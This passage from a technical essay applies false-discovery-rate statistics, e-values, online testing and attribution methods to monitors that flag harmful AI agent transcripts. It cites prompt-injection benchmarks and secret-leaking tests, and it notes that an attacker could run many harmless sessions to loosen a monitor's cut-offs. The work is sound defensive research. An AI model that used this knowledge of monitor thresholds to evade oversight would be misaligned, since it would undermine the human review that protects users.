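The guarantee holds if the harmless p-values are independent of each other and of the harmful ones. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli showed in 2001 that it also holds under a form of positive dependence, in which p-values tend to be low together. P-values computed from the same collection of harmless transcripts have this kind of dependence. If the collection has unusually low scores, every new transcript gets a lower p-value.

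With other kinds of dependence, the true FDR can exceed the target by a factor of up to roughly the logarithm of the number of tests, as *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025) notes. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction protects against this by dividing q by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m,

which is 2.9 for ten transcripts and 12.1 for 100,000. In the ten-transcript example, only the first would remain flagged, one fewer than with Bonferroni. The correction is stricter than Bonferroni whenever the number of alarms is smaller than that sum. An operator who expects nine alarms among 100,000 transcripts and distrusts the dependence would therefore do better with Bonferroni, which is also valid under any dependence.

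### Counting tokens, transcripts or tasks

An FDR target limits the share of flags that are false, counted in whatever unit the operator chooses. Suppose a monitor applies the procedure to tokens, and one harmful passage yields 200 correctly flagged tokens. A 10% FDR then allows about 22 falsely flagged tokens. If these fall in 22 different innocent transcripts, a reviewer has 23 transcripts to open, only one of them harmful, so the FDR over transcripts is 96%.

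*False discovery rate revisited* (Chumbley and Friston, 2009) raised this objection in brain imaging. In its example, a researcher detects 95 voxels in one truly active region and 5 false ones scattered around the brain. Five of the six detected regions are false, even though only 5% of the voxels are.

Chumbley and Friston also simulated images with a single square of signal and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to voxels, with a target false discovery rate of 5%. As the square grew from small to large, the share of detected regions that were false rose from about 46% to 89%. A larger signal adds true discoveries, which loosen the cut-off and let in more scattered false ones. More than 5% of the detected voxels were also false, partly because smoothing had spread the signal beyond the square and they counted every voxel outside it as false.

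They computed a p-value for each region from its size and applied the procedure to regions. In simulations, the share of false regions then stayed close to 5%. On a scan of one person listening to words, testing voxels produced eleven regions and testing regions produced six. The five extra regions were each one to three voxels in size. *Topological FDR for neuroimaging* (Chumbley, Worsley and colleagues, 2010) later did the same for peaks. But the p-values for regions came from random field theory, and the simulated noise had the kind of smoothness that the theory assumes. Eklund and colleagues later showed that real scans violate the theory's assumptions.

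The natural unit for controlling alarms is whatever a person reviews or the software interrupts, which may be larger than a transcript. An agent that fails at a task may try again, so one request can produce ten transcripts. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that if each attempt has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten independent attempts is 40%.

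Gao tested this with AgentDojo, a benchmark in which instructions hidden in tool results try to hijack an agent. The agent attempted each case ten times. One probe had an AUC of 0.92 over single attempts. But when its threshold was set so that safe attempts would trigger an alarm in at most 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Two other monitors, set to a 10% limit, raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases. By Gao's own standard, 38 cases are slightly too few for a firm conclusion, but the result shows that a good AUC over single attempts doesn't guarantee good detection over whole cases.

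The same arithmetic affects monitors that score each call to a model. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026), one agent pressed another for up to 20 rounds to reveal a secret, such as a password-like token. A probe scored each of the second agent's calls before the model wrote anything. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless calls, the probe caught 82% of the calls that leaked the secret. The test set had 38 leaks among 1,825 calls, so if 5% of the other calls set off the probe, there would be about 31 true alarms and 90 false ones, and about a quarter of the alarms would be true. Leaks are far more common in this test than in ordinary work. Raghav reports that stopping the agent at any alarm would halt most of the harmless episodes.

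### Evidence as a bet

P-values are awkward to combine when evidence arrives in stages or depends on earlier results. An e-value is an alternative measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the transcript is harmless.

An e-value can be pictured as the money a gambler has after betting one dollar against the claim that a transcript is harmless, at odds that give no expected profit if the claim is true. A gambler who ends up with 20 dollars was either lucky or right that the transcript is not harmless. For a harmless transcript, the average e-value is at most 1, so an e-value of 20 or more can occur at most 5% of the time.

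Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to such numbers. Their version, e-BH, flags the k transcripts with the largest e-values, where k is the largest number for which

the k-th largest e-value ≥ m/(kα).

With m = 10 transcripts and a target FDR of α = 10%, e-BH can flag one transcript if its e-value is at least 100, two if both are at least 50, and five if all are at least 20. If the largest e-values are 150, 60, 35 and 12, it flags the first three, because the third is above its threshold of 33.3 and the fourth is below its threshold of 25. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) notes that this is the same as applying the ordinary BH procedure to 1 divided by each e-value.

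Unlike the ordinary procedure, e-BH keeps the FDR at or below the target α under any dependence. Suppose e-BH flags R transcripts. Each flagged transcript makes up 1/R of the list and has an e-value E of at least m/(αR), so 1/R is at most αE/m. The false share of the list is the sum of 1/R over the flagged harmless transcripts, so it is at most the sum of αE/m over all harmless transcripts. Each harmless transcript's E averages at most 1, and there are at most m harmless transcripts, so the false share averages at most α. This last step doesn't require independence, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

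The price is that large e-values are hard to get. One standard formula converts a p-value into an e-value:

E = κ p^(κ−1),

with κ a number between 0 and 1 that the operator fixes beforehand. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.0001 becomes an e-value of 50. To flag nine of 100,000 transcripts at a 10% target, e-BH needs e-values of about 111,000. Even with the best κ, that takes a p-value of about 0.0000002, roughly forty times smaller than the ordinary procedure requires. An operator who already has one p-value for each finished transcript therefore gains little from this conversion.

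### Checking a session again and again

E-values are more useful while a session is still running. Multiplying them step by step gives a running product called an e-process, provided that each new factor averages at most 1 for a harmless session, given everything that came before. Ville's inequality implies that the product for a harmless session has at most an α chance of *ever* reaching 1/α. The operator can therefore check the product after every step and stop at any point, and the same bound still holds.

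Suppose a monitor marks 10% of steps in harmless sessions and 30% in harmful ones. Each session has a running score that starts at 1. Each marked step multiplies the score by 0.3/0.1, or 3, and each unmarked step multiplies it by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. In a harmless session the factor averages 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78, which is 1. Setting the alarm to go off when the score reaches 1/0.05, or 20, keeps the false-alarm rate over the whole session to at most 5%. Three marked steps at the start of a session bring the score to 27 and set off the alarm.

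This method works poorly when the session is long and the harm is brief. After 400 typical harmless steps, 40 of them marked, the total is below 10^(−20), and no short run of marked steps can bring it back to 20. CUSUM avoids this by putting a floor under the total, but Ville's bound doesn't apply to a total with a floor. The gambler can instead split the dollar into 500 equal stakes, one for each step at which the harm might begin, and leave each stake untouched until its step arrives. Ville's bound still holds, but in a 500-step session it then takes about seven marked steps in a row to raise an alarm. When the whole dollar was bet from the first step, three were enough at the start of a session. The extra evidence is needed because the harm could begin at any step, and the Bonferroni correction requires stronger evidence for the same reason.

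*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applied e-processes to agents to stop sessions that were going to end in a wrong answer. After each step, the method computes the ratio of how probable the scores so far are in failed sessions to how probable they are in successful ones. It estimates these probabilities from examples, so the ratio may not average 1. The paper therefore also offers a threshold calibrated on the highest totals of complete successful sessions. Across six datasets and three agents, this controlled false alarms better and detected more failures than simpler methods.

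*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) later reported less favourable results when it compared e-valuator with a single fixed threshold on the raw scores, calibrated on whole conversations or solutions. The version of e-valuator that relies on Ville's inequality exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% on mathematics problems solved by a small Mistral model. The calibrated version stayed within its limits. In two tests on harmful text, the calibrated version caught the most cases in one and the fixed threshold caught the most in the other. When the fixed threshold raised an alarm, it did so earlier.

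These tests concerned wrong answers and harmful conversations, most of them much shorter than a long agent session. The practical lesson probably carries over, because an operator who calibrates the threshold on the highest score of each complete harmless session has already allowed for every check during the session.

That approach fails when the record has no end, for example when an operator checks every day whether the monitor itself has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared methods for detecting drift in a language model that grades other models' outputs. Among streams with no drift, a standard test repeated without correction raised false alarms on 75% in one dataset and 67% in another. An e-process raised them on 3%. The daily check of whether p-values still have their expected distribution can also produce too many false alarms if it is repeated without correction.

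E-processes can also cover many sessions at once. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* notes that an operator can decide when to stop based on the data, then apply e-BH to the e-processes' current values, and the FDR guarantee still holds.

### When alarms can't wait for the full list

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure needs every p-value before it flags anything, but a monitor that reviews transcripts as they finish has to decide on each one before the later p-values are available. An online method can handle this by keeping a running allowance of permitted error. Each test uses up part of the allowance, and each discovery adds some back.

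Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, describes a widely used method called LORD. Its cut-off for test t is

α_t = γ_t W + (α − W) Σ γ_(t − τ),

where α is the target FDR, W is the part of it that serves as the starting budget, and the sum runs over the times τ of earlier discoveries. The numbers γ_1, γ_2, … shrink steadily and add up to 1, so the cut-off is highest just after a discovery and then falls. In Sargsyan's example, with a 5% target, five tests run as follows:

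| Test | p-value | Cut-off | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | yes |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | no |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | yes |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | no |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | no |

The first discovery raises the next cut-off ninefold. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, testing each at 5% gave a false discovery rate of 41%, while Sargsyan's system, which uses LORD, kept it near 1%.

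LORD suits a stream in which discoveries are fairly common, but harmful transcripts may be thousands apart. With Sargsyan's formula for γ, a 10% target and half of it as the starting budget, the cut-off 10,000 transcripts after the first alarm is below 0.0000004, less than a twentieth of the 0.000009 in the batch example. Two identical transcripts can also get different verdicts if only one arrived soon after an alarm. A stricter cut-off long after an alarm makes some sense if harm comes in bursts, for example after a faulty update, but someone trying to hide an attack could run thousands of harmless sessions first. The guarantee also requires harmless p-values to be independent of the others, and p-values for sessions by the same customer may not be.

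SAFFRON, a later method, estimates how many of the tested transcripts are harmless and saves budget when many are harmful. When only one transcript in 10,000 is harmful, it saves almost none.

Running the ordinary procedure separately on each day's transcripts is simpler, but it limits the expected share of false alarms only for each day, not for the whole year. Suppose the target is 10%, harm occurs on only five days of the year, and the monitor catches eight cases on each. Those days produce 40 true alarms and about 4 false ones. On the other 360 days every alarm is false, and the target allows alarms on about one day in ten, which adds at least 36 false alarms. About half of the year's alarms are then false, although every day met its target.

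### Searching for patterns in a model's behaviour

People also use transcripts to support general claims about a model, such as that it hides its mistakes when a deadline is near. This is a different statistical problem because an investigator can test such a claim again by running the model on new inputs, which wouldn't provide more evidence about a finished session.

Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such claims at Google DeepMind in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*. They had language models search for patterns in other models, including language models and image generators. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and another was to find situations in which an image generator draws mostly right-handed people. The searching model proposed patterns, queried the target model, and reported its apparent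 findings.

No list of true patterns exists for any of these models, so Madras and colleagues tried to reproduce each reported pattern with 100 new queries and estimated the FDR from the results. Without statistical control, the search methods had FDRs of 0.4 to 0.95, meaning that up to 19 in 20 reported patterns were false. The searching models had generalized from a few striking outputs.

To apply e-BH, they spent half the queries on the search and the other half on testing the candidate patterns it produced. This brought the FDR close to the 10% target on average, though some tasks stayed above it. It also led to 36% fewer true discoveries on average for the same number of queries.

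Part of that loss comes from having to fix the number of hypotheses in advance. If an investigator allows for 100 patterns but tests only 40, e-BH requires e-values 2.5 times as large as if the investigator had allowed for 40. DISCO, a method by Madras and colleagues, adjusts to the number actually tested. It queries each pattern in small batches, multiplies the resulting e-values, and stops testing a pattern once the product reaches 50 or after three batches. The total number of tests must not depend on the finer details of the results, so in the standard version the program that chooses the next pattern is given only the broad range in which each product lies. DISCO made more true discoveries than comparable e-value methods and kept the FDR below 10%.

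These results suggest that language models over-interpret examples when they investigate other models, and that testing on fresh data largely corrects this. They do not show how often a monitor is wrong when it flags a particular transcript as containing a harmful command.

### What an FDR target leaves out

The FDR does not measure misses. A monitor that never raises an alarm has an FDR of zero, and one that flags only the most blatant sabotage may have an FDR close to zero. An operator who reports only the FDR could therefore improve it by using a monitor that catches less sabotage.

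The false discovery rate (FDR) counts all alarms equally, so many correct alarms in easy cases can hide errors in the category that matters most. Suppose a monitor correctly flags 90 cases in which an agent wrote a test password into a log, and wrongly flags 10 cases as theft of customer data. Its FDR is 10%, but every theft alarm is false.

For rare and serious harm, a low false discovery rate (FDR) can be the wrong goal. If a person needs ten minutes to dismiss a false alarm, 100 false alarms take about 17 hours. Catching five attacks may easily be worth that time, even though the FDR is 95%. A 10% target would suit an operator who publishes a list of incidents without checking each one.

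A *family-wise guarantee* makes sense when a single false alarm would do serious harm, for example if the software responds by closing a customer's account without human review. It isn't needed if the software only pauses the session briefly to ask the user.

With a *fixed review budget*, the operator ranks each day's transcripts by score and has people read as many as they have time for, starting from the top. If they read the top 100 of 100,000, the monitor in the first table would give them about five of the ten harmful transcripts. That is more than ten times as many as it would catch if its threshold were set so that nine in ten alarms were true. Ranking needs no p-values, so errors in the null distribution matter only if they differ between kinds of transcript. But a fixed budget doesn't guarantee any error rate. On a day with 300 attacks, reviewers would still read only 100 transcripts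 unless someone noticed that nearly all of them were harmful and extended the search. Reviewers also can't measure how many cases they miss by reading a few of the remaining transcripts at random, because a random 100 would include one of the five missed cases only about once in 200 days.

*Weighting by severity* directs attention to the alarms with the greatest expected harm. A transcript with a 2% chance of containing the deletion of a company's database may deserve review before one with a 60% chance of containing a misplaced test file. To include severity in the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the operator divides each p-value by a weight chosen before seeing the scores, with the weights averaging 1 over all transcripts. For example, if the 10% of sessions with access to live customer data get a weight of 5.5 and the rest get 0.5, the guarantee still holds, and the monitor becomes more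 sensitive where mistakes would do the most damage. The procedure still counts all false alarms equally, whatever their weight.

*ScopeJudge* (2026), which studies monitors for agents that carry out security tests, recommends two settings because missed violations and false alarms have such different consequences. A missed violation is an attack on a system the agent had no permission to touch, while a false alarm interrupts a person who may stop reading carefully after enough of them. One setting catches most violations with few false alarms, and the other catches as many as possible before false alarms become overwhelming.

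### Alarm rates in use

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that decides whether the coding agent may act without asking. It checks commands, web requests and other risky actions before they run, while harmless ones such as reading a file skip the check. In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by employees, a quick first pass blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A second pass, in which the model reasons about whatever the first one flagged, reduced that to 0.4%.

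The full system missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be between about 8% and 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, it missed 5.7%.

The 0.4% rate is per action, so a session with 500 checked actions would have two false blocks on average and, if they were independent, an 87% chance of at least one. Anthropic limits the disruption from a false block by telling the agent why the action was refused and letting it look for another way to do the task. The software brings in a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in the session. Scattered false alarms would almost never reach either limit, though an agent that keeps retrying the same harmless command might.

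About 17% of the blocks are correct if one checked action in 1,000 is dangerous, and 2% if one in 10,000 is.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, include a refusal, correct or not. It also describes an experiment in which a research firm paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks with the agent and approve its commands. The firm replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

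The company was testing its own product, and the testers were busy with another task on code that wasn't theirs. Dedicated reviewers who know they are looking for harm would presumably do better. But if their attention also declines with each harmless case, doubling the number of alarms could lead people to recognise fewer attacks, even though the monitor flags more of them.

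## What does a flagged passage prove?

An alarm often doesn't show a reviewer which step in the flagged transcript was harmful, even if the monitor's false-alarm rate is exactly what the operator intended. Brain-imaging researchers have the same difficulty with statistically significant clusters of voxels.

A significant cluster shows only that at least one of its voxels is active. With a family-wise error rate of 5%, a researcher can make this claim about every significant cluster in a study, with at most a 5% chance that any of the claims is false. The test doesn't establish how many voxels are active or where in the cluster they are.

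### Larger clusters, vaguer findings

Woo, Krishnan and Wager (2014), in *Cluster-extent based thresholding in fMRI analyses*, give an example from scans of 33 people who felt painful heat. With a first cut-off of 0.01, they found two significant clusters, one of which covered more than 11 brain regions, including the thalamus, insula and cerebellum. The test shows only that something in the cluster responds to pain, not that all of these regions do.

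The *spatial specificity paradox* is that a larger cluster looks more impressive and usually has a smaller p-value, but supports a less precise finding. For example, "at least one of these 8,870 voxels is active" is less precise than "at least one of these 100 voxels is active".

Woo and colleagues also measured how much of a typical cluster is noise by adding artificial signals in 29 places to real scans of 23 people. At a first cut-off of 0.01, 44% to 71% of the voxels in significant clusters contained no signal, depending on the signal's strength. Stricter cut-offs reduced this share, but the strictest also missed more of the added signal. Software often lists several "peaks" within a large cluster, and Woo and colleagues warn that researchers can't assume all of them are active.

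### How much of a cluster is active?

The *true discovery proportion* is the share of a cluster's voxels that are really active. Goeman, Górecki and colleagues (2022), in *Cluster extent inference revisited*, show how to calculate a lower bound for it from an ordinary cluster analysis. Their main example uses scans of 80 people doing a memory task. The people had to recall either the last letter they had seen or the one two places before the end, and the analysis compared brain activity in the two conditions. Any cluster of more than 72 voxels was significant, and there were six:

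| Voxels in cluster | p-value | Lower bound, approximate method | Lower bound, guaranteed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,870 | below 0.001 | 37% | 26.5% |
| 8,526 | below 0.001 | 40% | 30.7% |
| 7,956 | below 0.001 | 33% | 20.1% |
| 6,652 | below 0.001 | 37% | 26.5% |
| 350 | 0.004 | 19% | 3.7% |
| 100 | 0.027 | 10% or 14% | 1.0% |

The paper gives both 10% and 14% for the smallest cluster. The approximate method can set the bound slightly too high, so it has no formal guarantee, while the guaranteed method tends to set it too low. The guaranteed method's bound of 1% for the smallest cluster is a single voxel, which is no more than the original test established. Its bound of 26.5% for the largest cluster is about 2,350 voxels. The large clusters are therefore the main findings after all, though most of their voxels may be inactive.

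These bounds come from *closed testing*. To claim that a region contains activity, a researcher tests that region and every larger set of voxels that includes it, each at the 5% level. The researcher can make the claim only if all of these tests are significant.

To see why this works, let N be the set of all inactive voxels in the brain, which the researcher doesn't know. A claim that a region is active is false only if the whole region lies inside N, and in that case N is one of the larger sets whose tests must be significant. Because N contains no activity, its test is significant at most 5% of the time. The chance of making any false claim is therefore at most 5% without further correction, however many regions the researcher tries, even if they chose the regions after seeing the results.

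The same tests give the lower bound. Suppose a region has 100 voxels, and the largest set of them that could be entirely inactive, according to the tests, has 80. Then at least 20 voxels are active. Testing every possible set would take far too long, so Goeman and colleagues look for the smallest number of voxels whose removal would break the cluster into pieces of at most 72 voxels, which are too small to be significant. That smallest number is a lower bound on how many voxels are active.

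Researchers can get higher bounds by accepting fewer detections. When Goeman and colleagues reduced the size limit from 72 voxels to 14, they had to raise the first cut-off from 3.1 standard deviations to 3.7. The significant clusters then contained 25,213 voxels in total, down from 32,454, but their approximate overall lower bound rose from 37% to 57%. At the extreme, a test of single voxels supports a claim about every voxel it detects. In 818 other sets of brain-imaging results, most of the significant regions had bounds below 20% to 30% at the usual cut-off.

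### Runs of tokens

The implication for transcripts has to be inferred, but it is simple to work out for a run of tokens. In an earlier example, the monitor marked tokens with p-values below 0.01 and raised an alarm at 20 marked tokens in a row, which happened in about 1% of harmless transcripts. Suppose it finds a run of 60. The run can be divided into three separate stretches of 20, each long enough to raise an alarm by itself. The operator can therefore be 99% confident that each stretch contains at least one harmful token, but that means only that at least 3 of the 60 tokens, or 5%, are harmful.

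The bound is lower than for the large brain clusters because a run is easier to break up. Removing one token splits a run in two, while splitting a solid block of voxels requires removing a whole layer.

A method based on the number of small p-values can give a better bound. Andreella, Hemerik and colleagues (2020), in *Permutation-based true discovery proportions for fMRI cluster analysis*, use a series of increasing cut-offs l_1, l_2, l_3 and so on. They choose them so that, with 95% confidence, fewer than u inactive voxels in the whole brain have p-values below l_u, for every u at once. The number of active voxels in any region S is then at least

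max_u (1 − u + number of p-values in S that are at most l_u).

In their illustration, S has 1,000 voxels and the best bound comes from the 97th cut-off, which implies that 328 p-values are at or below that cut-off. At most 96 of these can belong to inactive voxels, so at least 232 voxels are active. Andreella and colleagues set the cut-offs by permutation, which accounts for the correlations between voxels. A monitor's operator could set them from complete harmless transcripts.

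Bounds of this kind rely on the assumption that harmless tokens score the same whether or not harmful tokens are nearby. This may be false for a probe, because a model's activations at one token depend on the tokens before it. A malicious command could raise the scores of the harmless output that follows, and the monitor would then count some of that output as harmful.

The length of the flagged passage also affects how useful an alarm is. An alarm for a 40-token window leaves a reviewer about thirty words to check, while one for a 20,000-token window leaves about 15,000 and by itself shows only that something in them is harmful. An alarm for a whole session is even less specific. A language-model monitor may name the step it considers harmful, but a false-alarm rate measured on whole sessions doesn't show how often it names the right one. Nor do we know how often methods that trace a monitor's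 verdict back to particular tokens pick the right ones, unless someone has tested them on cases where the harmful step is known.

### When did the harm begin?

An operator who wants to undo damage needs to know when it began. If it began before the flagged passage, a backup made just before that passage may already contain the damage.

Researchers who record the brain's electrical activity (EEG) face a similar problem in working out when a response begins. They often group neighbouring time points into clusters and treat the start of a significant cluster as the start of the effect. Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019), in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data*, point out that the test doesn't support this, because its p-value applies to the cluster as a whole. *Enhancing reproducibility in developmental EEG research* recommends reporting that two conditions differ, not that there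 was a significant cluster between two particular times.

Rousselet (2024), in *Using cluster‐based permutation tests to estimate MEG/EEG onsets*, measured how far off the estimated start can be. He simulated recordings in which an effect began at 160 milliseconds, grew to a peak and ended at 342. He then estimated the start in 10,000 simulated datasets with several methods:

| Method | Median error | Estimates that were too early |
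|---|---|---|
| Start of the significant cluster | 34 ms late | 0.3% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg procedure | 22 ms late | 32.3% |
| Threshold based on the maximum | 44 ms late | 1.5% |
| Change-point detection | 24 ms late | 5.6% |

The methods marked the effect's start late, probably because it began faintly. The cluster's start was late by nearly a fifth of the effect's duration. Change-point detection, which looks for changes in the mean and variance of the scores, had the smallest average error, but Rousselet had set it to find exactly two changes.

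Early estimates may be more common in real data. Rousselet reports that in Sassenhagen and Draschkow's simulation, the cluster began too early more than 20% of the time. They used noise from a real recording with many electrodes, whereas he used artificial noise and one electrode. A cluster can start too early when scores just before the effect are high by chance and join the cluster.

Rousselet also argues that none of the significance-based methods tests when an effect begins. A beginning is a change from no effect to an effect, and a non-significant result at an earlier time doesn't show that the effect was absent then.

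Monitors that accumulate evidence have a similar problem. CUSUM raises an alarm some way into the harmful run, and a common estimate of the run's start is the first token after the running total was last at zero. In the earlier seven-token example, this correctly gives the third token. But a few high scores before the harm would make the estimate too early, and low scores at the start of the harm would make it too late. A cautious operator would restore a backup from well before the estimated start.

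### Evidence chosen because it looks strong

Reviewers will naturally look first at the highest-scoring token in a flagged transcript, and because they chose it for its score, that score is much weaker evidence of harm than it looks. Among a million harmless tokens with independent, normally distributed scores, the highest score averages about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. A harmless token chosen in advance would score that high only about once in two million times.

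This mistake is called *circular analysis*, or double dipping. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues define it as using the same data to select what to analyse and to analyse it, when the result isn't independent of the selection. They found it in 57 of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. The distortion may often have been small or irrelevant to the papers' main claims, so they don't conclude that those claims were wrong.

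This bias can also be very large. In one test, Kriegeskorte and colleagues used a program to predict from brain activity which of two judgments a person was making about a picture. It was right more than 90% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The same procedure did about as well on random numbers. They had trained the program on one half of the data and tested it on the other, which is normally sound, but they had used both halves to choose the voxels. When they chose the voxels without using the test half, accuracy fell to chance for both the random numbers and the judgments. The program could still recognise the kind of object in the picture about 75% of the time, so that part of the result was real.

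Selection can distort results even in a region that is truly active. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They selected voxels that responded more to A than to D, then used the same data to compare A with B. The difference was significant at the 5% level in 20 of 100 simulations, because the selection favored voxels in which noise had raised the response to A.

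In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) questioned reports of correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality. Random error in either measure limits how high the correlation should be. If 70% of the variation in one measure and 80% in the other is real, the expected correlation is at most √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.75. Researchers who choose the voxels with the highest correlations and then report those same correlations can get figures above this limit. In *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies”*, Nichols and Poline (2009) called the argument overstated and objected to the demand that researchers retract or restate results. They agreed that researchers must correct for the number of tests, but said the field already knew this.

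One remedy is to select by something unrelated to the result. Bowman, Brooks and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the circularity in circular analyses*, find the time window where the average of all recordings from both conditions peaks, then test whether the conditions differ in that window. They show that this does not raise the false-alarm rate under reasonable assumptions. In a transcript, a reviewer could test only the steps that send data to an outside address, whatever their scores. If 20 of a session's 500 steps do this, the Bonferroni cut-off at the 5% level is 0.0025 instead of 0.0001. The reviewer should calculate the p-values by comparing these steps with harmless ones that also send data out, since sending data out may raise even an innocent step's score.

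### A flagged window of 50 steps

Suppose a monitor marks any step with a p-value of 0.05 or less. A harmless session of 500 steps then has about 25 marked steps. The monitor raises an alarm if any 50 consecutive steps include at least 11 marked ones. If harmless steps are independent, at most 1.3% of such sessions raise an alarm. In practice, the operator should check that figure on complete harmless sessions.

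In one session, the monitor flags steps 301 to 350, of which 14 are marked. We can be nearly 99% confident that at most ten of the marked steps are harmless, and therefore that at least four are harmful. If only 11 steps had been marked, the same reasoning would have shown at least one harmful step.

The reviewer can also narrow the search, because the limit of ten harmless marks applies to any shorter stretch within the window. If 12 of the 14 marked steps are between steps 310 and 325, at least two of those 12 are harmful, though the reviewer still can't tell which ones.

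Suppose the most suspicious step in a 500-step session is step 318, with a p-value of 0.0004. A harmless session of that length has about an 18% chance of containing a p-value that low, so the score alone is weak evidence that step 318 is harmful. The chance is only about 2% for 50 ordinary harmless steps, but it would be circular to apply that figure to the 50-step window around step 318, because the monitor chose that window for its high scores.

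The operator therefore needs fresh evidence about individual steps. Running the same probe again would give the same score. A second probe trained on the same examples would probably share many of the first one's mistakes. If two monitors' scores for harmless tokens have a correlation of 0.7, harmless tokens that score 4.9 on the first will average about 3.4 on the second, which could be mistaken for strong confirmation.

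A better second check might be a language model that reads each of the 14 marked steps with the text around it. To hold the chance of any false accusation to 5%, the operator would use a cut-off of 0.05/14, or about 0.0036, for each step. The p-values should come from harmless steps that the first monitor also marked, since these are the most likely to mislead the second. A p-value that low requires at least 279 such steps. About a dozen harmless sessions would supply them, but taking one step from each of several hundred sessions would be safer, because steps from the same session tend to be alike.

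If three of the 14 steps pass this check, the operator has good evidence that those three in particular are harmful. If none passes, the operator still has evidence that the window contains harm. The second check may not be sensitive enough, or the harm may lie in a combination of steps that look harmless individually, so someone should read the whole window.

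## Can attribution methods find the decisive tokens?

An operator who asks which part of a flagged transcript mattered may want to know which tokens raised the monitor's score, or which step made the session go wrong. These can be far apart in the transcript. Suppose that at step 40 an agent opens a web page containing hidden instructions from an attacker, and at step 300 it uploads the user's files. The monitor's score may depend almost entirely on the upload command, although the session went wrong when the agent read the page.

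*Attribution methods* estimate how much each token or passage in a model's input contributed to its output. They explain a monitor's score whether or not the score is right. If a monitor flags a harmless session because a code comment contains the word "exploit", a perfect attribution method will identify that word as the cause of the false alarm, even though the word is not evidence of harm.

An operator can also apply these methods to the agent, with the harmful action as the output and everything before it as the input. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this, built from more than 1,300 agent sessions. Each session has a label for the earlier component, such as an instruction or a tool result, that was the main cause of an action. Some unsafe actions also have labels for the steps in between. Two simple attribution methods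 varied widely in accuracy across the benchmark's settings.

### Attention weights and gradients

The simplest attribution method averages the model's attention weights over all heads, layers and output tokens, and then over the tokens in each passage. Because each head's weights add up to 1, the average weight per token is inversely proportional to the transcript's length. If the weight were divided evenly across a million-token transcript, a 40-token command would get 0.004% of it. The command can get far more, but only if its attention scores are well above those of the other tokens.

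*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes two further problems. Within a passage, most of the attention weight falls on a few tokens, often punctuation such as full stops, and the weights on the others are mostly noise. The weight also divides among passages that support the same output. If an attention head scores m such tokens equally, none of them can get more than 1/m of its weight. When the researchers added more malicious passages while keeping the total length fixed, the highest weight on any important token fell.

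AttnTrace averages only the five highest attention weights in each passage. It also repeats the calculation on 30 random subsets, each containing 40% of the passages, so that competing passages appear together less often.

A *gradient* measures how much the output would change if the numbers representing a token changed very slightly. This can mislead when the model is already certain. If a monitor puts the probability of harm at 0.999, a slight change to even the decisive token hardly affects it. *Integrated gradients* gets round this by starting from a neutral input, such as blank tokens, and changing it gradually into the real one. If F is the monitor's score, x the real input and x′ the neutral one, the share of the i-th input number is

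(x_i − x′_i) × ∫ ∂F/∂x_i (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

A token's share is the sum of the shares of the numbers that represent it. The shares of all tokens add up to F(x) − F(x′), the full rise in the score. Software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at a series of points, so using 50 points takes 50 forward and backward passes over the whole transcript.

Suppose the score is 0 for a blank transcript and 1 for the real one, so the shares add up to 1. A 40-token command actually accounts for 0.6 of the score, or 0.015 per token, and the rest of the transcript accounts for 0.4. Each token's estimated share has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.001.

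| Tokens in the transcript | Average share per token | Estimate for the command | Estimate for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.6 ± 0.006 | 0.4 ± 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.6 ± 0.006 | 0.4 ± 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.6 ± 0.006 | 0.4 ± 1.0 |

At a million tokens, the small errors add up to more than the whole score, so the operator can't tell how much the rest of the transcript contributed. The command is still easy to find, because the largest error on a single harmless token is only about 0.005.

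The command becomes harder to find if the monitor relies less on it in a long transcript. If the command's real share fell to 0.04, or 0.001 per token, about 160,000 harmless tokens would score above 0.001 by chance. Adding up the shares over the whole command would still reveal it, at about six standard deviations.

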